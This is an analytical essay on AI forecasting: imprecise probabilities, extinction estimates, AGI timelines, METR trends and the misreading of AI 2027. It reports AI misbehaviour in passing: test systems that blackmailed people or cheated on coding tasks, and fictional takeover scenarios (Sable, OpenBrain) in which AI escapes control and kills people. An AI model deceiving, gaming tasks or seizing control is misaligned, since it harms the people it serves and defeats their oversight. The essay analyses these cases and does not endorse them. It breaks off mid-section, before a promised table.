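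Lewis argues that forecasters should give the exact number and say how far new evidence could move it, which he calls its resilience. A forecaster might say that there is a 12% chance of a famine in South Sudan this year, but that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by six points. Another might say 12% and add that they are 95% sure a group of superforecasters would give a figure between 0 and 45%. Rounding 12% to 10% would introduce an error of one-sixth into every later calculation that uses it, such as the value of a relief programme, and readers still wouldn't know how much the figure might change.

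Such statements can be partly checked, because forecasters can do the five hours of work and see how much their estimates change. The statements must also be consistent with the current estimate, which must equal the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a one-in-five chance that further work will raise an estimate from 12% to 45%, the other possible estimates must average about 4%. A forecaster who expects further work only to raise the estimate should raise it now.

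This is the most informative of these methods, and it suits important numbers in written forecasts. Lewis concedes that it is overkill for everyday purposes, such as telling a friend when you will be back from town.

### When the evidence may support no number

All these methods work only if there is a number to qualify. The economist Frank Knight argued that for many business decisions there is none. In 1921 he distinguished risk, where people can work out the chances, as in roulette, from uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes took a similar view in 1937, writing that for such matters as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatsoever".

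Keynes also objected to giving possibilities equal probabilities just because one knows nothing that favours any of them, since the probabilities then depend on how one divides the possibilities. Someone who knows nothing about a rocket might give "it reaches orbit" and "it doesn't" 50% each. They could just as reasonably list "it reaches orbit", "it explodes" and "it falls short", and give each a third. Ben's 50% therefore depends on how he chose to divide the possibilities, while Ann's does not.

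Some philosophers conclude that a rational person in Ben's position has a set of probabilities, such as every value from 10% to 80%, rather than a single one. They call these imprecise probabilities. Unlike with the ranges above, Ben does not treat any figure in the set as likelier than another, so he can't average them. The view fits how people react to small changes. If Ben's probability were exactly 50%, he should prefer a bet on the rocket to a bet on a coin with a 49% chance of heads, but prefer the coin if its chance were 51%. Many thoughtful people in his position would not change their preference over so small a difference.

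The philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argued against this view with a pair of bets. Bet A costs Ben $10 if the rocket succeeds and pays him $15 if it fails. Bet B pays him $15 if it succeeds and costs him $10 if it fails. Ben knows he will be offered both bets, one right after the other.

| Probability of success | Expected gain from A | Expected gain from B | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | −$7.50 | $5 |
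| 50% | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5 |
| 80% | −$5 | $10 | $5 |

Taking both bets earns $5 whatever happens, so it would be foolish to refuse both. Anyone with a single probability will accept at least one, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. But if Ben's probabilities run from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good on some of them and bad on others. He therefore seems free to refuse A and then B, giving up a certain $5.

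Defenders of imprecise probabilities can answer that Ben should judge the two bets as one plan and accept both. Elga replies that once Ben has refused A, he stands to win or lose the same amounts on B as if nobody had offered him A, so his refusal shouldn't affect his choice. Philosophers still disagree about whether that reply succeeds.

Elga's argument is about how people should choose, and does not show that Ben's evidence supports only one probability. An adviser can honestly report that the evidence is compatible with anything from 10% to 80%. Anyone acting on that advice still needs a consistent way to choose, and the simplest is to use a single figure within the range.

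### Probabilities of human extinction

The dispute has practical consequences when experts estimate the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to governments using such forecasts, though not to their use as an academic exercise or as a help to private decision makers. They argue that a government owes people reasons when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for this risk.

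One way to justify a probability is to count similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have proposed as reference classes the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Data on AI's present harms don't solve the problem either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend drawn from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but would describe current technology and not the future systems that people worry about.

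Another way to justify a probability is to derive it from a tested theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, which nobody has observed, because thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls as size increases. No comparable theory links the progress of AI to human extinction.

That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, backed by a good record on other questions. But good forecasters disagree widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

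| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quarter of answers ends at | Median | Upper quarter starts at |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor add that past scores can't show whom to believe, because exaggerating very small risks hardly affects them. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, with the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better score, and they conclude that such exaggeration is undetectable.

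This conclusion is too strong. The calculation has the two forecasters judge different events, so chance differences in the difficulty of their questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both judged the same events, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% would matter. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone correctly gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, about three should happen, and there is only a 5% chance that none will. A more practical objection remains, which is that nobody has a list of hundreds of settled questions that resemble human extinction, and skill at judging other rare events might not apply to it.

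### The defence of a number, and the replies

Alexander's essay, published a few months earlier, defends giving probabilities for all kinds of events that happen only once. He starts with an expert who studies the plans for a Mars landing and fairly reports that one is "very unlikely" by 2050. But landing on Pluto or reaching another galaxy by then is also very unlikely, so the expert needs a percentage to show how unlikely a Mars landing is. "Unlikely" could mean 5% or 25%, which makes it of little use to people who would act differently at each.

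Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader who relies on such figures will do better over time than one who guesses. He sees no reason not to call a number that works this way a probability. For AI, he accepts that people should hold their figures more lightly, but thinks a number is still the clearest way to state a lightly held opinion.

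The argument from language holds up well, and the rounding study supports it. The argument from Samotsvety works for questions like those on which the team has a record, but Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no such record for extinction. Alexander's weakest claim is that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attack it on their podcast Increments, in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024). It also faces Keynes's objection, since dividing the outcomes into "extinction, a lesser disaster or neither" would give extinction a probability of one third. But Alexander does not rely on 50% in practice. He says that people do know something, for instance that most technologies have not destroyed the world, and that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. Such knowledge can rule out some figures, but it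 isn't enough to choose between 0.4% and 3%.

Masrani had earlier described an alternative to assigning numbers in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, where he advises people to propose courses of action, criticise them, and choose whichever best survives the criticism, with more rounds for more important decisions. This may well improve a policy, but it helps less with deciding how much money to spend on a danger that nobody has managed to rule out by argument.

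Narayanan and Kapoor's essay drew replies within weeks. The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismissed it as a misunderstanding of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief and needs no reference class. This answers the claim that such numbers are meaningless, but the essay's main question is whether a government can justify a costly rule with one person's degree of belief. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus addressed this question more directly, arguing that probabilities make forecasters accountable because the public can see who keeps being right about AI progress. Such a record would be useful evidence of how well a forecaster understands AI, but it would not test predictions about whether advanced AI would lead to extinction.

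Critics also replied that the same uncertainty applies to the effects of restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and suggest that restricting AI development could increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident about how restrictions would affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. A reader of the essay *Probabilities, prioritization, and Bayesian mindset* similarly commented that a decision maker may want to halve a risk whatever its level. The value of halving it still depends on that level.

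Lohn (2026) takes a middle position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but argues that policymakers can ask them for things other than a probability.

How precise a probability a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk of extinction, but costs enough that it is worth adopting only if the risk is above 1%. The rule is worth adopting at the AI experts' median of 3% but not at the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, and neither group has a track record that settles which figure to use. A government that rejects both figures must still decide whether to adopt the rule, and if it refuses because of the cost, it is acting as if the risk were below 1%. Now suppose a much cheaper rule is worth adopting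 at any risk above 0.01%. Both medians are above that threshold, so the government does not need to choose between them, or to settle whether the risk is 3% or 4%.

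## Predicting that advanced AI will come and predicting when

Some of the people most certain that AI will destroy humanity decline to say when. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds an AI far smarter than people, using anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They defend giving no date by distinguishing easy calls, which hold however the details turn out, from hard calls, which depend on the details.

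### Easy calls and hard calls

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two everyday examples of easy calls from the book. A lottery player will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers the player will pick or which will come up. An ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can predict where each of its molecules will end up.

Their historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1933 he was the first to realise that nuclear chain reactions were possible, according to a page on the book's website, *Why write a book about superhuman AI as an extinction threat?* In 1939 he wrote a letter warning the United States about nuclear weapons. Another page, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, points out that he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years, though that would have been useful.

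People who guessed dates for new inventions have often been badly wrong. In 1903 the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew about two months later. Between 2021 and 2023, the estimated date on Metaculus for the first "truly general AI" moved from 2049 to 2037 and then to 2033. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody knows when superhuman AI will arrive, and that a government that waits to know the date may never act.

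They make two easy calls about AI, on different grounds. The first is that advanced AI will come. Yudkowsky had already argued this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), on the grounds that researchers keep working and making progress on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can), and that human brains show the problem has a solution. The second, according to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

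### How an undated claim can be overconfident

A prediction without a date is less exact and so more likely to be true, but the speaker can still be too sure of it. People can predict that a lottery ticket will lose because they can calculate the odds, and that an ice cube will melt because they have seen many melt. There are no comparable odds or observations for superhuman AI, so a prediction that it will come needs an argument that the details don't matter.

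*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI called Sable. At many points Sable tries several tactics, and it doesn't matter which of them works. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the book, but in his *Book Review* he picks out three hard steps in the story. Sable's many copies must work together, Sable must get well ahead of rival AIs, and people must fail to mount a coordinated response. If each step were 90% likely given the earlier ones, the story would have a 73% chance of happening. Disaster might also come by other routes, but a sceptic can reasonably doubt that it is as safe a bet as ice melting. Mowshowitz would add "probably" before "dies" in the title. Lawfare calls the thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds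 a superhuman AI.

A claim without a date is also hard to refute. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AGI will arrive one day and thinks that, if it is possible, it has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. After 20 years without it, they should still be 86% sure that it will arrive. If they had instead given a 90% chance of it arriving within those 20 years, they would have to admit that their forecast missed.

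Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a similar complaint about the claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They have a stake in the answer because they run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts how superhuman AI will behave but nothing testable about earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite current systems that blackmailed people in tests or cheated on coding tasks, which they see as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human.

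One reader answered that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. That may be true, but if the theory and its rivals predict the same behaviour from today's AI, observing that behaviour shouldn't make anyone more confident in the theory either. All the confidence then has to come from the argument itself. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people with a model solid enough to produce a date should also be able to make bold predictions about the nearer future. It is fair to ask the same of someone who is nearly certain of the eventual outcome.

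### "I don't know" against a modelled date

In that essay, Yudkowsky was attacking a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. In 2020 she estimated the arrival date of "transformative AI", meaning software that would speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

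Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using "anchors" from biology, such as the computation that a human brain performs or that all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She then projected how much computation AI developers could afford each year, given falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms. The predicted date was when they could afford enough to train the AI.

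Yudkowsky objected that people had tried this before. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that by about 2010 supercomputers would perform ten trillion operations a second, which he thought would match a human brain, and he expected human-level AI around the same time. Supercomputers that fast arrived in 2008, but human-level AI did not. In Yudkowsky's view, the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power an AI would need given that knowledge. Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but his forecast failed because he knew almost nothing about the other two.

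He was also unimpressed by Cotra's wide range, because he thought that averaging several versions of a faulty method only made the result look more authoritative. He noted that for decades people had predicted human-level AI in about 30 years, and that Cotra's report had done so again. He advised discarding the model and admitting that nobody would get a useful warning until perhaps two years before human-level AI arrived.

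The essay is a dialogue, and Yudkowsky gives his imaginary opponents from Open Philanthropy some good replies. They ask whether the model at least sets a rough upper limit on the date, since developers would use any method they found sooner that needed less computing power. Yudkowsky answers that nobody knows whether the method that needs more would work at all. They then point out that he cannot both call the estimate uninformative and say that it is predictably too late. He concedes the point and separates the two claims. He now holds that the model provides little information about the date, and he gives it as his own view that Cotra's dates are too late.

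Yudkowsky thought that naming years was harmful and had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities, but he accepted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. A commenter tried to work out that median when he returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* in December 2025. In 2017 Yudkowsky had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he had tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten, which would be in about 2028. Yudkowsky replied to the commenter that saying "I don't know" is better than saying "a bunch of wrong stuff".

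The bet was partly a joke and the tweet is vague, so neither is a proper forecast. But people may credit someone for a hint that turns out right, whereas if AI doesn't kill everyone in 2029, Yudkowsky can say that he never gave a date. He has been wrong about dates before. He recalls in his essay that he once had a T-shirt reading "Singularity 2005", and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions about technology at each stage of his career. His later reluctance to give dates may show that he learned from this.

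In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander reviews Cotra's model and finds that she predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly well. The biological anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancelled out. Her large mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to underestimate how fast the effective computation available for training would grow. She predicted 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

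Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as a factor of about a trillion. Closing it would take about 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, or about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had researched least. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and assumed slower progress than the study found. But she did not widen her forecast enough to reflect this uncertainty. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised the model for treating such inputs as single values instead of ranges, which made it overconfident. Letting the growth rate vary would have given early dates a higher probability.

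Alexander judges the 2050s "no longer plausible" partly because other forecasters now expect AGI sooner, but their forecasts are also untested. Nobody can score Cotra's median yet, and the 10% chance she gave transformative AI by 2031 would not look foolish even if it arrived that year. Yudkowsky's argument has not fully come true either. He expected a new approach to AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees no such change so far. Progress has mostly come from the growth in computation that Cotra was measuring.

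On balance, the modelled date was more useful than "I don't know". Because Cotra published her inputs, other people could find and correct the one that was wrong, which they couldn't have done with an intuition. But Yudkowsky was right that a long report can make a number look more certain than it is, and a reader who planned as though 2052 were certain would have been worse off than one who admitted having no idea.

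### The case for a wide spread

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should stop choosing between "short" and "long" AI timelines and spread their probabilities widely, which lets them admit ignorance while still giving numbers. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median year is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

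Ord's main reason for giving a wide range is that well-informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI will almost certainly amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2030. Ege Erdil, one of the critics from Mechanize, gives 2045 as his median estimate for when AI will be able to do all remote work. Ord says that anyone with a narrow range would have to think it very unlikely that any of the people who disagree sees the matter more clearly.

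Disagreement between experts should widen a listener's forecast. Suppose one expert's 80% range is 2028 to 2032, another's is 2040 to 2060, and the listener trusts them equally. The listener's 80% range should start shortly after 2028, when the first expert gives a 20% chance that advanced AI has arrived, and end shortly before 2060, when the second gives an 80% chance. This is wider than either expert's range. The listener should also give at most 10% to the years between the two ranges, because neither expert gives those years more than 10%.

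Ord adds that many of these experts already have wide ranges, including Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the public associates with early dates. Much of the apparent disagreement may come from people describing different parts of similar forecasts. Ord's forecast is consistent with both a worried person's statement that AI could transform the world within a few years and a more cautious person's statement that it will more likely take ten or twenty.

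Ord's forecast is also skewed further toward long timelines than a lognormal curve, which treats doubling and halving alike. A lognormal curve with a median of 12 years and a lower end of 3 would have an upper end of 48 years, while Ord's upper end is 100.

The argument is weakest on whose disagreement counts. In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky mocks a character who wants everyone to move towards the views of "reasonable people", meaning the character's own friends. A forecaster who averages the views of AI researchers in San Francisco will get a different answer from one who averages those of economists, and the members of either group may have copied one another. Ord's advice also gives too little weight to someone who has better evidence than the rest.

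A wider spread is also not always more modest. Yudkowsky gives the example of an extremely wide forecast for AGI, with a median of 50,000 years. If the chance is the same every year, this forecast gives AGI only a 1.4% probability of arriving in the next thousand years, which is very confident. Ord avoids this mistake by giving about 20% to the next five years, but someone who answers "it could take centuries" to every question about AI may be making it.

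### Planning for a date that is not the likeliest

Ord concludes from his forecast that an author shouldn't abandon a book just because transformative AI might come soon. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He thinks that governments prepare too little for an early arrival, but that people who already work on AI risk may neglect slow projects, such as founding a research field.

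Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he agreed with much of this but that most people in the field should still focus on the possibility that advanced AI comes soon. He puts the chance that AI research is fully automated within two and a half years at perhaps 25%, and within five years at 50%. His main argument is that preparing for early arrival does the most good, because if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the danger will probably be greater, and the world will look more like today's, which makes it easier to plan for. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early.

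The disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt depends less on the forecast than it seems to. They could agree on every probability and still give different advice, because they disagree about the value of the work. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming late, and a person must prepare for one or the other. Preparing for the early date is better if it would do more than four times as much good, if AI comes early, as preparing for the late date would do if AI comes late. If the chance of early arrival is 25%, it has to do only more than three times as much good.

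Listeners can easily misread such advice, because what someone prepares for is poor evidence of the date they expect. A person who spends all their time preparing for AI in 2028 may think it will probably come later, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

### How a date moves with its inputs

Forecasters who use measured trends to predict a date often rely on data from METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. METR estimated the length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

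Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to complete a task that takes a person a working month, or 167 hours. If the trend continues,

days to wait = doubling time × log₂(167 ÷ length today)

| Length of task today | Doublings needed | Wait if it doubles every 89 days | Wait if it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 382 days | 842 days |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 301 days | 663 days |
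| 55 hours | 1.6 | 143 days | 314 days |

With the best estimate of 16 hours, the wait is about 300 days at the faster rate and about 665 days at the slower one. Across the whole interval, the wait ranges from about 140 days to about 845. The model was evaluated in March 2026, so AI could reach month-long tasks at any time from the summer of 2026 to the summer of 2028.

Even this range leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is at the edge of what METR can measure and the target is far beyond it. The earliest of these dates has already passed, and METR could not use its current tasks to tell whether the prediction came true.

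The predicted date depends as much on the choice of target as on the data. A forecaster who thinks that AI must complete tasks lasting a working year has to add another 3.6 doublings, which take about 320 days at the faster rate and about 700 at the slower one. An employer might also want the AI to succeed nine times out of ten instead of half the time, which would make the date later still.

The table is no reason to give up on forecasts, however. All six waits end before 2029, so anyone who trusts the trend can say "by the end of 2028" with much more confidence than "in January 2027". The table doesn't show whether the trend can be trusted.

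### Four dated claims

Several prominent figures in AI have named dates, and some of those dates have now arrived.

| Claim | Stated confidence | What would settle it | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will do better than radiologists within five years | "Completely obvious", though "it might be ten years" | Unclear: reading scans, or the whole job? | Missed for the whole job at five years, and almost certainly at ten |
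| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | "I think" | Unclear: whose code, and counted how? | Amodei says it came true at Anthropic; no agreed measure |
| Amodei, January 2025: AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026–2027 | "Most likely" | No agreed test | Open until the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 | A goal that it "may totally fail" to meet | OpenAI's own judgment | Met, according to OpenAI |

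Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He made an exact claim with great confidence, and his advice would have been harmful to follow. In 2025 the Mayo Clinic had over 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to the New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This narrower claim has held up better, since AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide which scans to do, and nobody in 2016 could have known from Hinton's words that he was leaving out this work.

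Whether Amodei's prediction about code came true can depend heavily on how it is judged, and he gave no rule for judging it. In October 2025, a month after his deadline, he said that the 90% figure was true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. Yet *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The two figures may count different things, since programmers write a good deal of code that never goes into a finished product, but the later figure is still lower than the one he had predicted for September 2025. Amodei had also said that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months, and judging by merged code, it was not doing so even at Anthropic. He was right that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code, which many people doubted at the time, but he had not limited his claim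 to Anthropic.

His stated confidence about 2026–2027 changed within weeks. In January 2025 he called those years the most likely time, but in February he said that AI would "possibly" reach a similar level by then and "almost certainly" by 2030. The two statements are compatible, because the most likely two years can still have a probability below 50%, but someone who heard only the first would probably have thought he was more confident than that. The second is the better forecast because it adds a later deadline and says how sure he is of each date. If 2030 ends without such an AI, that will count heavily against him, much more than a miss in 2027 would.

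OpenAI's claim was a goal that the company could work towards, rather than a forecast. Sam Altman, its head, announced it without saying how it would be tested. On 6 September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that it had reached the goal by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. This doesn't prove that OpenAI missed its goal, since human interns need help too, but a stricter judge might have said that it did.

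OpenAI also aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI published a test for this now, outsiders could run it and determine whether the company had succeeded without relying on its judgment.

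## How a range of years became a single date: the case of AI 2027

The public can take a forecast to be a single date even when the forecasters gave a wide range. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story, month by month in places, in which AI overtakes people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a top record in competitions, did much of the numerical work. Neither thought it more likely than not that this would happen so soon, but many people thought they did.

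The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI makes the company's progress on algorithms 50% faster. A year later China steals a copy of OpenBrain's best model, and AI starts doing most of the research that improves AI. An AI that codes better than any person arrives in March 2027. Superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every mental task, arrives in December. In one of the story's two endings, the company races ahead and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and people survive.

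Five supplements to AI 2027 give numerical forecasts, including one of how long it will take to build the superhuman coder. In a box at the end of the story's 2026 section, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that everything after that point is much less certain. They add that the climb from a research engineer's abilities to superhuman ones, which takes about a year in the story, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In the introduction, they call it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, a much weaker claim than the title suggests.

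### Why the story kept its date

When the authors began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median year of 2027 for AGI. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2031 at publication. The year in the title, originally Kokotajlo's median, was by then roughly the authors' modal, or most likely, year.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 podcast interview, Lifland says that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Kokotajlo has given the same reason, adding that a one-year delay would not have changed what the story implied. Lifland also explained in an online discussion that the story was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because the team preferred to give one person the final say. The other authors found 2027 plausible enough to go along with it.

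The AI 2027 team chose to write a detailed story knowing that it would almost certainly get details wrong. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that a specific account gives other people something to dispute and build on, and feels more real to a wide audience than an abstract argument. For example, the team had to specify the goals of OpenBrain's AI, so they wrote down several possibilities and used the one they thought most likely. Lifland recalls giving it perhaps a 10 or 20% chance.

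Choosing the most likely event at every step can also make a story too uneventful. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. Nothing very strange will probably happen in any one month, but the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63%. He thinks the team should probably have included more such events, although critics would then have picked out each one as absurd.

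The same problem affects the date. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum compared the scenario to a project that someone expects to take six months. The steps in a written plan might add up to only four, because the other two months are for delays that nobody can name in advance. Likewise, a story in which AI research goes roughly to plan will tend to end before the author's median year. That is a fair way to write a story if readers know it leaves out such delays.

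### How the range was lost

The title gave a year but no probability. The authors said in a footnote that their medians were later. Kokotajlo says he also explained this to a New York Times reporter before publication, and didn't expect people to treat the difference as so important. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. On 22 November 2025, after complaints, the authors added a note to the introduction saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their modal year.

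Lifland told AXRP that one reason for writing two endings to AI 2027 was to avoid seeming too confident. But the endings split only after AI has taken over most of the research, so they show uncertainty about whether people survive and not about when the danger comes.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of the world. The headline in Inc was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". In the AI 2027 scenario, humanity goes extinct in only one of the endings, and not until 2030. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of error.

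| Error | Where the authors found it |
|---|---|
| Implying that they had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal year with a new median, or with the new model's output | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Treating the model's default output, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

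How far the forecast seems to have slipped depends on which figures one compares. The table below treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year, as the authors do.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year with his new modal year | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median with his new median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2½ years |
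| Kokotajlo's modal year with his new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3½ years |
| Kokotajlo's modal year with Lifland's new median | 2027 | Start of 2035 | 7½ years |

Only the top two rows compare figures of the same kind. The newspapers were right that Kokotajlo had changed his mind, since 2½ years is a large shift in nine months, but they mixed different kinds of figures, which made the change look bigger than it was. The authors accept part of the blame. They call the second error "tricky" to avoid because they had not prominently reported their old medians or their new modal year.

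The model's website added to the confusion by showing the date that results from setting every input to its median, which can differ a good deal from the median date. Suppose that AI must pass through two stages, each with a median of two years and the lopsided lognormal spread described earlier, with a sigma of 1. Adding the medians gives four years, but the median of the total is about 4.9 years if the stages are independent, because either stage may take much longer than two years and neither can take less than zero. Subtracting medians can mislead in the same way. Lifland's median dates for automated coding and for AGI were three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was only about a year and a quarter.

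Kokotajlo's full forecast from early 2026 for when AI will match top experts at virtually all mental tasks, as Ord reports it, is spread over decades. It peaks in 2028, but the chance of reaching that level by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. At least 10% of the probability falls by the end of 2027, which leaves at most about 18% for 2028, the most likely year. The range for superintelligence is even wider, and a reader of Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% range for it ended in 2195.

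### The critique of the timelines model

Newspapers made the forecast look more exact than it was. In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued that the numerical work behind it was also weaker than it looked. He examined the supplement that forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. The forecast starts from METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, using the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. The supplement set this at 15 minutes in early 2025, doubling every 4.5 months. The main forecasters disagreed about how long a task the superhuman coder would have to manage. Lifland put it at ten years of human work, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

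The model gave roughly equal weight to two curves. On one, the doubling time stays the same. On the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that after n doublings the time elapsed is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, so on this curve AI can do tasks of any length by about the start of 2029. Titotal's main complaint was that this happens almost regardless of where AI starts. The table compares the curves before the model adds any speed-up from AI doing research, and counts a month of work as 167 hours.

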